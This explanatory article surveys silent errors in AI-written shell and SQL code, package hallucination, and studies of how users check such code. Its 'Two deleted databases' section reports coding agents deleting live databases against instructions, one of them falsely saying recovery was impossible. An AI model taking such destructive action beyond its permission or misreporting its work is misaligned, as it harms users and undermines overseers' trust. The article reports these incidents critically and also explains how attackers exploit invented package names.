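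Leaving the first `sort` out of the log count has a similar effect:

```
awk '{ print $1 }' access.log | uniq -c | sort -rn | head
```

If the log contains requests from 10.0.0.5, 10.0.0.5, 10.0.0.9 and 10.0.0.5, in that order, the command prints 10.0.0.5 twice, with counts of 2 and 1. A careful reader would notice the repeated address in three lines of output. But for a busy log, `head` shows only the ten longest unbroken runs of requests, so an address whose requests are spread out may not appear at all. The user can test the command by counting one address separately. Here `grep -c '^10\.0\.0\.5 ' access.log` gives the correct total of 3.

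A pipeline can also report success after an early step has failed. Suppose someone asks for a compressed backup of a database, with a message when it is finished:

```
pg_dump shop | gzip > shop.sql.gz && echo "Backup complete"
```

If `pg_dump` is piped into `gzip` and can't log in to the database, it prints an error, but `gzip` still runs successfully on empty input. Bash normally treats a pipeline as successful if its last program succeeds, so the command prints "Backup complete" and leaves an empty backup. Someone running it by hand would see the error above the message, but if it runs every night on a schedule, the error may go to a log that nobody reads. A quick test is to run the command on a database that doesn't exist, which should make it fail but instead produces the same success message.

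The Bash setting `set -o pipefail` corrects this by making the pipeline fail if any program in it fails. But it can also report a failure when the result is right. In the log count, `head` stops reading after ten lines, which can make the `sort` before it end with an error. *BashCoder-R1* (Xu, 2026) lists unchecked failures among the flaws that generated Bash scripts tend to contain, along with mishandled unusual cases and fragile assumptions about the system.

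Some silent errors come from an ambiguous request rather than wrong syntax. In an example from *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), an analyst asks how many items bought in November were returned. The analyst wants the number of different products, which is 2, but the assistant adds up the units and answers 5. Both are reasonable readings of "items", so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mismatch, but listing the matching rows would show two products.

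Two interpretations of a request can give the same answer until the data changes. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives an example with three completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order that has no amount yet. SQL, the usual language for querying databases, skips missing values when it adds up a column, so the total is $100 whether or not the query includes pending orders. Once somebody enters $50 for the pending order, the query that includes pending orders gives $150, while the one that excludes them still gives $100.

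Liang and colleagues tested how often two queries that give the same answer stop agreeing when the data changes. They used 1,206 pairs of queries, with each pair covering two readings of an ambiguous question. They swapped two values in one column of the data and ran both queries again. In 424 pairs, the queries had agreed before the swap but gave different answers after it. The swap was artificial, so the result does not show how often ordinary updates would make two readings disagree. But it does show that a correct total on the first run is weak evidence that a script will stay correct when it runs every Monday.

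### Commands that delete the wrong files

The order of words matters in `find`, which works through its conditions and actions from left to right. Suppose someone wants to remove temporary files, whose names end in `.tmp`, from a folder and everything inside it. The first command below is wrong and the second is right:

```
find . -delete -name '*.tmp'
find . -name '*.tmp' -delete
```

The first command deletes each file before checking its name, so it empties the folder. Neither command prints anything when it succeeds, so the screen looks the same after both. The manual for `find` warns about this mistake. Replacing `-delete` with `-print` in the same position shows the mistake without deleting anything, because the first command then lists every file and the second lists only the temporary ones.

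Spaces in file names cause a different problem. Suppose a folder contains `old report.log` and `report.log`, and the user asks for a command to delete the logs whose names start with "old":

```
find . -name 'old*.log' | xargs rm
```

`xargs` splits the names it receives at spaces before passing them to `rm`, which deletes files. So `rm` receives `./old report.log` as two names, `./old` and `report.log`. It prints an error because no file called `old` exists, then deletes `report.log`, which the user wanted to keep. The error message makes it look as if the command only failed. Replacing `rm` with `-n 1 echo` shows the split by printing each name on its own line. Adding `-print0` to `find` and `-0` to `xargs` fixes the problem because the programs then separate names with a character that file names cannot contain.

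Moving files can destroy them too. Suppose the owner of the four hundred scanned letters asks for a command to put them in a folder called `archive`:

```
for f in scan*.pdf; do mv "$f" archive; done
```

The command works if the `archive` folder exists. If it doesn't, `mv` renames the first letter to `archive`, then overwrites that file with each later letter, so only the last one survives. The command normally prints nothing. A trial on copies of three letters would expose the fault, since only one file would remain. Writing `archive/`, with a slash at the end, makes `mv` stop with an error if the folder is missing.

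A command can also begin correctly and then do damage. The command that corrupted Westenfelder and colleagues' container ended with `rm -f /dev/null`, which deletes the file Linux uses to discard unwanted output. Many commands end in `2>/dev/null`, which hides error messages, so the model may have garbled that ending. An administrator's account can delete `/dev/null`, but an ordinary account usually can't.

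### How often wrong code runs normally

Two studies from 2026 let us compare wrong answers from code that ran normally with other failures. Liang and colleagues had two models write SQL for 155 ambiguous questions. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues examined 580 tasks on which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent, had scored zero.

| Study and system | Ran normally but wrong | Other failures | Share that ran normally |
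|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, GPT Sol | 177 | 6 | 97% |
| Liang and colleagues, Doubao Lite | 276 | 11 | 96% |
| Yan and colleagues, DS-STAR | 405 | 175 | 70% |

These are shares of the failures, not of all answers. DS-STAR gave a wrong result that looked normal on 38% of all 1,054 tasks that Yan and colleagues used. Many of the tasks required several steps or a search through many files, and the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not among the strongest models of late 2026. A leading model probably makes errors far less often when joining two clean tables.

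The SQL figures also count as wrong many answers that a user would accept. Liang and colleagues asked each model for up to four readings of every question, and counted a query as wrong if its result matched neither of the reference answers. In a sample of 100 of these wrong queries, 46 returned different columns from the reference, sometimes just in a different order. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) analysed 930 SQL translations that a benchmark had marked wrong, and attributed 627 errors to unnecessary columns next to the expected data, which a user can easily see and ignore.

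The more serious faults involved joins and totals. Of the 100 sampled queries, 28 used the wrong table or join and 27 calculated totals or counts differently from the reference; some did both. In one case, the model's query counted friends for all 16 students, including two who had none, while the reference left those two out. The user might have preferred the model's version.

*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) looked at 174 queries for Oracle databases that ran but returned the wrong result. An estimated 60–70% grouped the data wrongly, 15–20% joined tables wrongly, and 15–20% dropped or reversed a condition. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) gives an example of wrong grouping. The query was supposed to find subscribers who follow a creator with more than one channel. It instead counted channels across all the creators each person followed, so it wrongly included people who followed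 two creators with one channel each.

Better information about the database mainly removes errors that are easy to notice. The Oracle study gave the model the database's current structure, and estimates that this cut failures caused by wrong assumptions about that structure from about 469 to at most 6. The 174 wrong results were unrelated to such assumptions. Coding agents may have a similar effect, since they can read an error message and try again before the user sees anything. The total number of errors then falls, but a larger share of the remaining errors produce no error message.

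Failures seem to be visible more often in shell commands than in SQL. In Li and colleagues' test, between 23% and 47% of failing runs ended with an exit code (the number a program returns to report whether it worked) that indicated success. One reason may be that a database will run almost any query with valid syntax and column names, while a shell command often needs a particular file or program to exist.

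### Turning silent errors into messages

Software can catch some of these faults by refusing to run doubtful steps, as it does in RADAR, an agent built by Yan and colleagues. When the task was to place two top-five lists side by side, DS-STAR joined them without specifying which rows matched. This paired every row in one list with every row in the other and produced a neat table of 25 rows. RADAR's software rejected a similar join before it ran, and the model then paired the entries by rank.

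RADAR also checks conditions against the data. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", a search for "United States" would return nothing and look like a genuine empty result. If RADAR has already seen all the values in the column, it rejects the search and lists them. *Same Data, Different Schemas* found that queries returning only zeros, missing values or no rows were a common error across models.

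On the same 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors and DS-STAR made 405. Faulty transformations, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect a join with no matching condition, but usually not that the user wanted last year's figures.

### Commands that pass through a second shell

A correct command can become wrong when the user runs it on another machine. People often do this with `ssh`, which connects to a remote computer, by putting the command in double quotation marks:

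```
ssh server "awk '{ print $1 }' access.log | sort | uniq -c"
```

The user's own shell reads the text first. Inside double quotation marks, it replaces `$1` with its own value, which is usually empty. On the server, `awk` then prints whole lines instead of addresses, and almost every line has a count of 1. The user can spot the fault from the full log lines in the output, or by putting `echo` in front of `ssh` to print the command as the server would receive it.

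Li and colleagues tested this problem on 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact piece of text to a file. They ran each model's command directly, then again through an extra shell. The eight model set-ups succeeded on 79% to 100% of tasks when the commands ran directly, but on only 20% to 30% through the extra shell. Three-quarters of the tasks contained deliberately awkward text, so the drop would be smaller in ordinary work, but success still fell by 29 to 57 percentage points on the 14 ordinary tasks.

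Some models did much better when the request mentioned the extra shell. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 91%, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 stayed at 30%. Saving the command as a script and running that avoided the problem for every model. ShellCheck, a program that looks for common mistakes in shell code, flagged only about a third of the commands that failed because of the extra shell, since each command was correct by itself.

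### Packages that don't exist

Python and JavaScript programs often rely on packages, ready-made code that users download from public registries. Models sometimes name packages that nobody has published. This usually does little harm, because the installer reports that it can't find the package. But if an attacker has noticed that models invent a certain name and has published malicious code under it, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code can run on the user's machine.

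Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Of the resulting 2.23 million package names, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. An attacker benefits most from names that a model invents repeatedly, so the researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each ten times. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%.

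The rate for commercial models has changed little since. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) sent the same kinds of request to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
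| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the large gap between open and commercial models seems to have closed among stronger models. Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models did not exist. Comparisons with 2024 are rough because Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models which packages the code needed, while Churilov took names only from the answers themselves.

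Invented packages are also hard to count because the name in a Python program can differ from the name in the registry. Correct code may therefore appear to use a package that doesn't exist. After Churilov corrected for this and checked the registries directly in November 2026, the rates were about a fifth lower than in the paper's earlier versions.

Attackers have rarely used these names so far. Of 2,282 names the models invented, 25 (about 1%) appeared in a registry within roughly six months, and Churilov confirmed malware in one. Researchers sometimes register such names to protect users, so the others are not necessarily attacks. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

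Many routine scripts avoid the risk because they need no extra packages. Python's standard library can rename files and read CSV tables, and the log count uses programs that come with most Linux systems. When a script does need a package, finding it in the registry doesn't show that it is safe, because an attacker may have put it there. A link from the documentation of a project the user already trusts is better evidence.

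### Two deleted databases

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an app with the agent, had told it to change nothing without permission. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin restored it, although the agent had reported that this was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

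The second case happened on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident online, as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent sent one request to Railway, which hosted the data, and deleted the live database and the backups stored with it within nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS lost months of data and was offline for 30 hours.

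Crane blamed failures at two vendors as well as the agent's decision. The agent could send a request that deleted live data, and Railway's system deleted the backups along with the database. The mistake would have done much less damage if PocketOS had kept a recent copy somewhere the agent could not reach. Crane's account is first-hand, but it comes from a customer in dispute with its suppliers.

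In both cases, the agent later wrote what news reports called a confession. These texts are poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did, because a language model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it is true. A log of the commands is better evidence. Two widely reported cases also do not show how often agents delete data, because nobody has counted the sessions in which agents could have deleted data but did not.

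## Whether users catch errors and understand the code

Much of assistants' faulty code runs without an error message, so users find the mistakes only if they check the result or read the code. Surveys suggest that most people check quickly and alone. In experiments, many participants missed errors even when told to look for them. People who let an agent write their code also tend to understand it less, which matters more for some scripts than for others.

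### How people say they check

O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *More code, less validation*, surveyed 868 scientists who write code, nearly all at US universities. The later version is titled *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. Most who used AI relied on a general chat assistant such as ChatGPT, and they rated how productive it made them.

The best predictor of that rating was how many lines of generated code a person usually accepted at once, although it explained only about 10% of the variation. People with little programming experience also tended to feel more productive, as did those who rarely tested their code or had it reviewed. They may judge progress by the amount of code and not notice its faults, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone's code was correct. Beginners may really gain more, and some respondents accepted long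 drafts that they intended to rewrite.

The survey also asked users to describe one recent task and how they had decided the result was acceptable. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) sorted 506 of these accounts. Data handling, such as merging tables or changing their format, was the most common task, at 24%.

| How people judged the result | Share of accounts |
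|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known or earlier one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

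Some accounts mention several methods, but half mention only one. "Ran the code" often means only that no error message appeared, and that check would miss a silent error. People were somewhat more careful with data handling, where 26 of 121 accounts mention only running the code. The true figures for all these methods are probably higher, because respondents wrote a sentence or two from memory and may have left out checks they took for granted.

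Experienced programmers reported much the same checks as beginners. People with less than about four years' experience tended to have more confidence in the tool than in themselves, while those with more experience tended to have more confidence in themselves. Respondents' confidence that they could judge the output was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task. A colleague's assurance that a script is fine is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested it.

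### Checking the procedure and checking the data

Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts judge analyses that ChatGPT had produced in 2023. The analysts saw the request, the code, a plain-English explanation and the tables from each step, but could not ask ChatGPT further questions. They made 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error.

The analysts checked the procedure by reading the assistant's explanation or code to see what it had done, and checked the data by looking through the tables to see whether the numbers made sense. They started with the procedure in 41 of the 52 checks. Once they suspected a problem, they switched to the data or kept checking it a little more than half the time.

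Checking the procedure can reveal a wrong step even when the result looks normal. In a question about incoming flights, two analysts saw from the explanation alone that ChatGPT had applied its steps in the wrong order. But checking the procedure can miss anything unusual in the data. When asked to list the best-rated Nivea products, ChatGPT overlooked a separate brand called Nivea Men. Its steps look sensible to anyone who doesn't know about that brand, and one analyst found the mistake by looking through the tables. Checking the code that joins orders and customers has the same weakness, because the code is correct for a table without duplicates, and a user would have to look at the data to see that a customer appears twice.

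Users who check the data can still miss a mistake that produces believable numbers, especially if the assistant has influenced what they expect to see. One analyst used ChatGPT's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched. Another doubted a table, compared it with the explanation and code, and became convinced that it was more or less correct. It is safer to estimate the answer from the original data before reading the explanation.

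Analysts often noticed errors faster when ChatGPT had stated its assumptions. In one task, it wrote that it was assuming a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, and two analysts spotted the mistake. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that stating assumptions helps. Still, asking an assistant to list its assumptions about each column takes little effort.

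Analysts who didn't know Python could often follow the steps by translating them into a language they did know, such as SQL. Some still felt unsure of their conclusions because they couldn't fully read the code.

Gu and colleagues set out to describe how people check, so their study doesn't report how often people caught errors. Their analysts also had unusually good conditions for checking. They practised on an example with a deliberate mistake, knew that code could run and still be wrong, and worked at their own pace. People working to a deadline would probably check less.

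### How often people miss errors

Two experiments described earlier give rough rates at which people miss errors. Kazemitabaar and colleagues' participants declared a data analysis finished while an error remained in 31 of 108 attempts, and Bono's security analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that an agent had wrongly cleared. Neither rate applies directly to shell commands, but participants in both experiments missed many errors even though their task was to find them.

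In an older but widely cited study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people short programming tasks that involved security, such as encrypting text or adding a record to a database. An assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, was available to 33 of them but not to the other 14. The assisted group wrote less secure code but was more likely to believe its code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into wording their requests produced fewer security flaws. Articles such as Bloor Research's *Code of Silence* still cite the experiment as a general warning. But Codex is many generations old, and someone who only renames their own files has little reason to worry about attackers.

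In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the programming forum. They also had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time and overlooked the mistakes in them 39% of the time. The 52% figure is a poor guide to current models. The 39% figure may be a better one, because overlooking mistakes depends on readers as well as on ChatGPT, but it comes from only 12 people.

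People also struggle to judge an assistant's advice about office software. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024), 16 people used GPT-4 for help with Excel and PowerPoint. One version of the assistant could draw on the programs' documentation and gave more accurate answers, but participants didn't notice the difference. They often followed instructions word for word even when these were wrong, and many failed to complete the tasks.

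Newer studies look at agents, which can test their own work. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar program. The types of developer who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing the program themselves. Ten people are too few to establish a general pattern. Letting the agent check its own work can be sensible if it runs a real test, but an agent that has misunderstood the request may test for the wrong thing.

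*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) is a very small study of a task unusually close to routine scripting. Four software engineers used an agent to write a script that had to find the Excel workbook with a sheet called "dashboard", copy three columns from it and create a new workbook. The engineers read the agent's plan fairly carefully, lost interest while it worked and then looked mainly at the finished file. One noticed inconsistencies in the output and gave the agent clearer instructions until the file was right.

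Once the correct file appeared, none of the four changed the code. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. Four people are too few to show how engineers in general behave, and forgetting the number of functions does no harm. But only two could analyse the code well enough to feel confident about unusual cases, which matters more because the file on the screen would not have shown how the script handled them.

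The leading models of late 2026 make fewer mistakes than those in most of these studies, but users don't necessarily catch a larger share of the mistakes that remain. Users may even become less careful after a long run of right answers, much as BCG's consultants became more confident in ChatGPT on questions it nearly always got wrong.

### How much people understand of code they didn't write

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand code that an agent has written for them. They randomly assigned computer science students to one of two assistants, both based on GPT-4.1, and analysed results from 54 of them. One assistant was an agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that could not see those files and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

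The students had 50 minutes to build a web page with a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to open it, and had 20 more minutes to extend the game, for example with a reset button. Nobody knew about the questions or the extension in advance. Everyone used the chatbot for the extension.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but they did worse on most of the questions.

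| Question about the student's own code | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The average of the four rows is about 67% with the agent and 84% with the chatbot. Guessing would have scored 50% on the second question, so the agent's users barely recognised their own code. That is unsurprising if they never read it, and at work they could open the file. The third question is more worrying because students saw the code and still often chose the wrong purpose for it. The fourth also showed them the code, but the two groups' scores did not clearly differ. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that the agent's users understood how the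 page behaved even though they knew the code less well.

When participants had to extend their programs, the agent's users did little better than the other group. Their average score was about 4 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting with better code raised the agent group's score by about 18 points and that weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. This breakdown is less certain than the comparison of the two groups, because participants were randomly assigned to use the agent, but their understanding of the code was not randomized.

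The design may also have held the agent group back. The agent group had only a five-minute warm-up with the chatbot before the extension, while the others had used it throughout the first task. The chatbot was also much more restrictive than ordinary ChatGPT, which will write a complete script on request. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people who copy scripts from a chat assistant understand them better than people who use an agent.

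Among students who used the agent, the seven who approved changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. The groups were small, and the seven had already scored higher on a quiz about web programming. Even they did worse than the average chatbot user. Students with the agent recognised that they understood less, but most still preferred it.

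Shen and Tamkin's experiment tested whether people learned a tool they had not used before. They gave 52 mostly junior engineers programming tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The assisted engineers finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could explain. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted engineers averaged 50%, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code.

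Some assisted engineers did well on the quiz, mainly those who asked the assistant to explain its code or the ideas behind it. Those who repeatedly had it debug their code did worst, and those who only had it write the code also scored low. These subgroups were very small, and the people who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Still, the pattern suggests that people can learn while using an assistant if they use some of the time saved to ask questions.

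### When a script that runs once needs understanding

Someone who wants to find out just once which addresses send the most requests needs to know what the numbers mean and how to check them, for example by counting one address separately. They don't need to understand `uniq`. One scientist in O'Brien and colleagues' collection used a function without fully understanding its mathematics, and felt no need to. They tested whether it returned the results they expected, which can be better evidence than reading the code when the mathematics is unfamiliar.

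Understanding the code matters more when running it can itself do damage. A user needs to know what a command that deletes or renames files will do before running it, even if it runs only once. If it stops halfway, the user also has to work out which files it has already changed, which is hard without knowing the order in which it handles them.

Understanding the code also matters when other people will rely on the result. A scientist who publishes a figure has to be able to say how the script treated missing values, even if nobody runs it again. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) directs its advice at software that people will use more than once. Whether code will be reused is a reasonable guide to how much effort to spend on making it tidy and readable, but it is less useful for deciding how carefully to check a deletion or a published total.

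A command that someone needs often may be worth learning. In the invented example from the first section, the assisted route takes 2.3 minutes if the user catches every error, and typing the command from memory takes one minute, so learning it saves 1.3 minutes per use. If learning the command properly takes 20 minutes, the user recovers that time by the sixteenth use. An administrator who needs it every working day reaches that point in about three weeks, but someone who needs it twice a year would take eight years and would probably forget it between uses.

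### What quick checks can catch

The table compares five checks for a short script. The times are rough estimates, and all rise with the size of the data.

| Check | Time | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run, which prints each action without doing it | 1–2 minutes | Wrong files or wrong new names | Problems that appear only when files change |
| Small sample with a known answer | 3–5 minutes | Wrong logic or wrong grouping | Any case that is not in the sample |
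| Row counts and totals before and after a join | Under 1 minute | Lost or duplicated rows | Errors that cancel out, wrong columns |
| Backup | 1 minute or more | Nothing, but it makes damage reversible | Damage noticed after the backup is gone |
| Explanation by the model | About 1 minute | A wrong option or a misread request | Surprises in the data |

The practical advice to use dry runs, row counts and backups is based on how the faults arise. Some evidence from people's work or from experiments supports the other two checks.

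A **dry run** suits commands that move, rename or delete files. For the four hundred letters, the user could make the script print only the new names and pass them through `sort | uniq -d`, which lists any duplicates. This takes seconds and is more reliable than reading all four hundred. But a dry run, unlike a trial on copies, would not have revealed the missing `archive` folder, because the printed commands look right and the overwriting starts only when `mv` runs.

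Running the code on a **small sample with a known answer** is the most demanding of these checks, because the user has to work out the right result independently. One scientist in the survey made two small data files for this, with answers that were easy to see. A sample can miss an error unless it includes the cases the code gets wrong. For example, without the first `sort`, the command still counts addresses correctly if the first three lines of a log come from 10.0.0.5, 10.0.0.5 and 10.0.0.9. If the order is 10.0.0.5, 10.0.0.9 and 10.0.0.5, it lists the first address twice, which makes the mistake obvious.

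*Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 drafted scientific code and the author compared its results with exact answers from formulas. The comparison revealed three errors, including a wrongly blurred disc in a test image. Many programmers rerun old tests to see whether the results have changed, but this cannot find a mistake that was there from the start. The case is one author's experience, so it shows that comparing results with exact answers can work, but not how often. According to the paper, exact answers are not enough alone.

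**Row counts** are the quickest check on a join, but they can miss errors and raise false alarms. Suppose a table has 1,000 orders. One order belongs to a customer who appears twice in the customer table, and another belongs to a customer who is missing. A join that keeps only matching rows doubles the first order and drops the second, so the result still has 1,000 rows. Comparing total sales as well would reveal the problem unless both orders were for the same amount. One of Gu and colleagues' analysts raised a false alarm, thinking that a merged table had the wrong number of rows when the analysis was correct.

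A **backup** can greatly reduce the harm from a missed mistake, though it doesn't help anyone find one. In the example from the first section, missed errors raise the expected time per command to about 7.5 minutes. If the damage is lost files and a backup cuts the loss from two hours to ten minutes, the expected time falls to about 2.6 minutes, plus the time to make the backup. The copy has to be somewhere the script cannot reach, and the user has to keep it until they have checked the result properly. A backup doesn't help if a wrong sales total has already gone into a report.

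An **explanation by the model** is quick to get and can expose a misunderstanding, as it did with the hotel rankings, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments with AI decision aids in which explanations could make people rely more on the AI whether or not it was right. Those experiments were not about code, but two analysts in Gu and colleagues' study went wrong in a similar way. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the agent summarised its edits and showed each change, yet its users still understood their code less well. An explanation is more useful if the user has already decided what to check, such as whether the command counts time since the last access or the last change.

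Users can also ask the model to write tests. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* recommends this for finding unusual cases, but warns that the tests may be wrong or incomplete. *Twelve quick tips for AI-assisted coding in science* describes "paper tests", which pass without checking the logic, for instance because the model invented input values that suit its own code. For a short script, it is probably better to ask the model only for awkward cases, such as two letters with the same date, and work out the right answers without it.

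The better the model, the less checking is worthwhile. In the first section's example, two extra minutes of checking saved time overall because 15% of answers contained an error. If a better model is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check saves about 35 seconds on average and is not worth doing. But if a missed mistake would destroy eight hours' work, the check saves about 2.4 minutes on average and is still worth doing.
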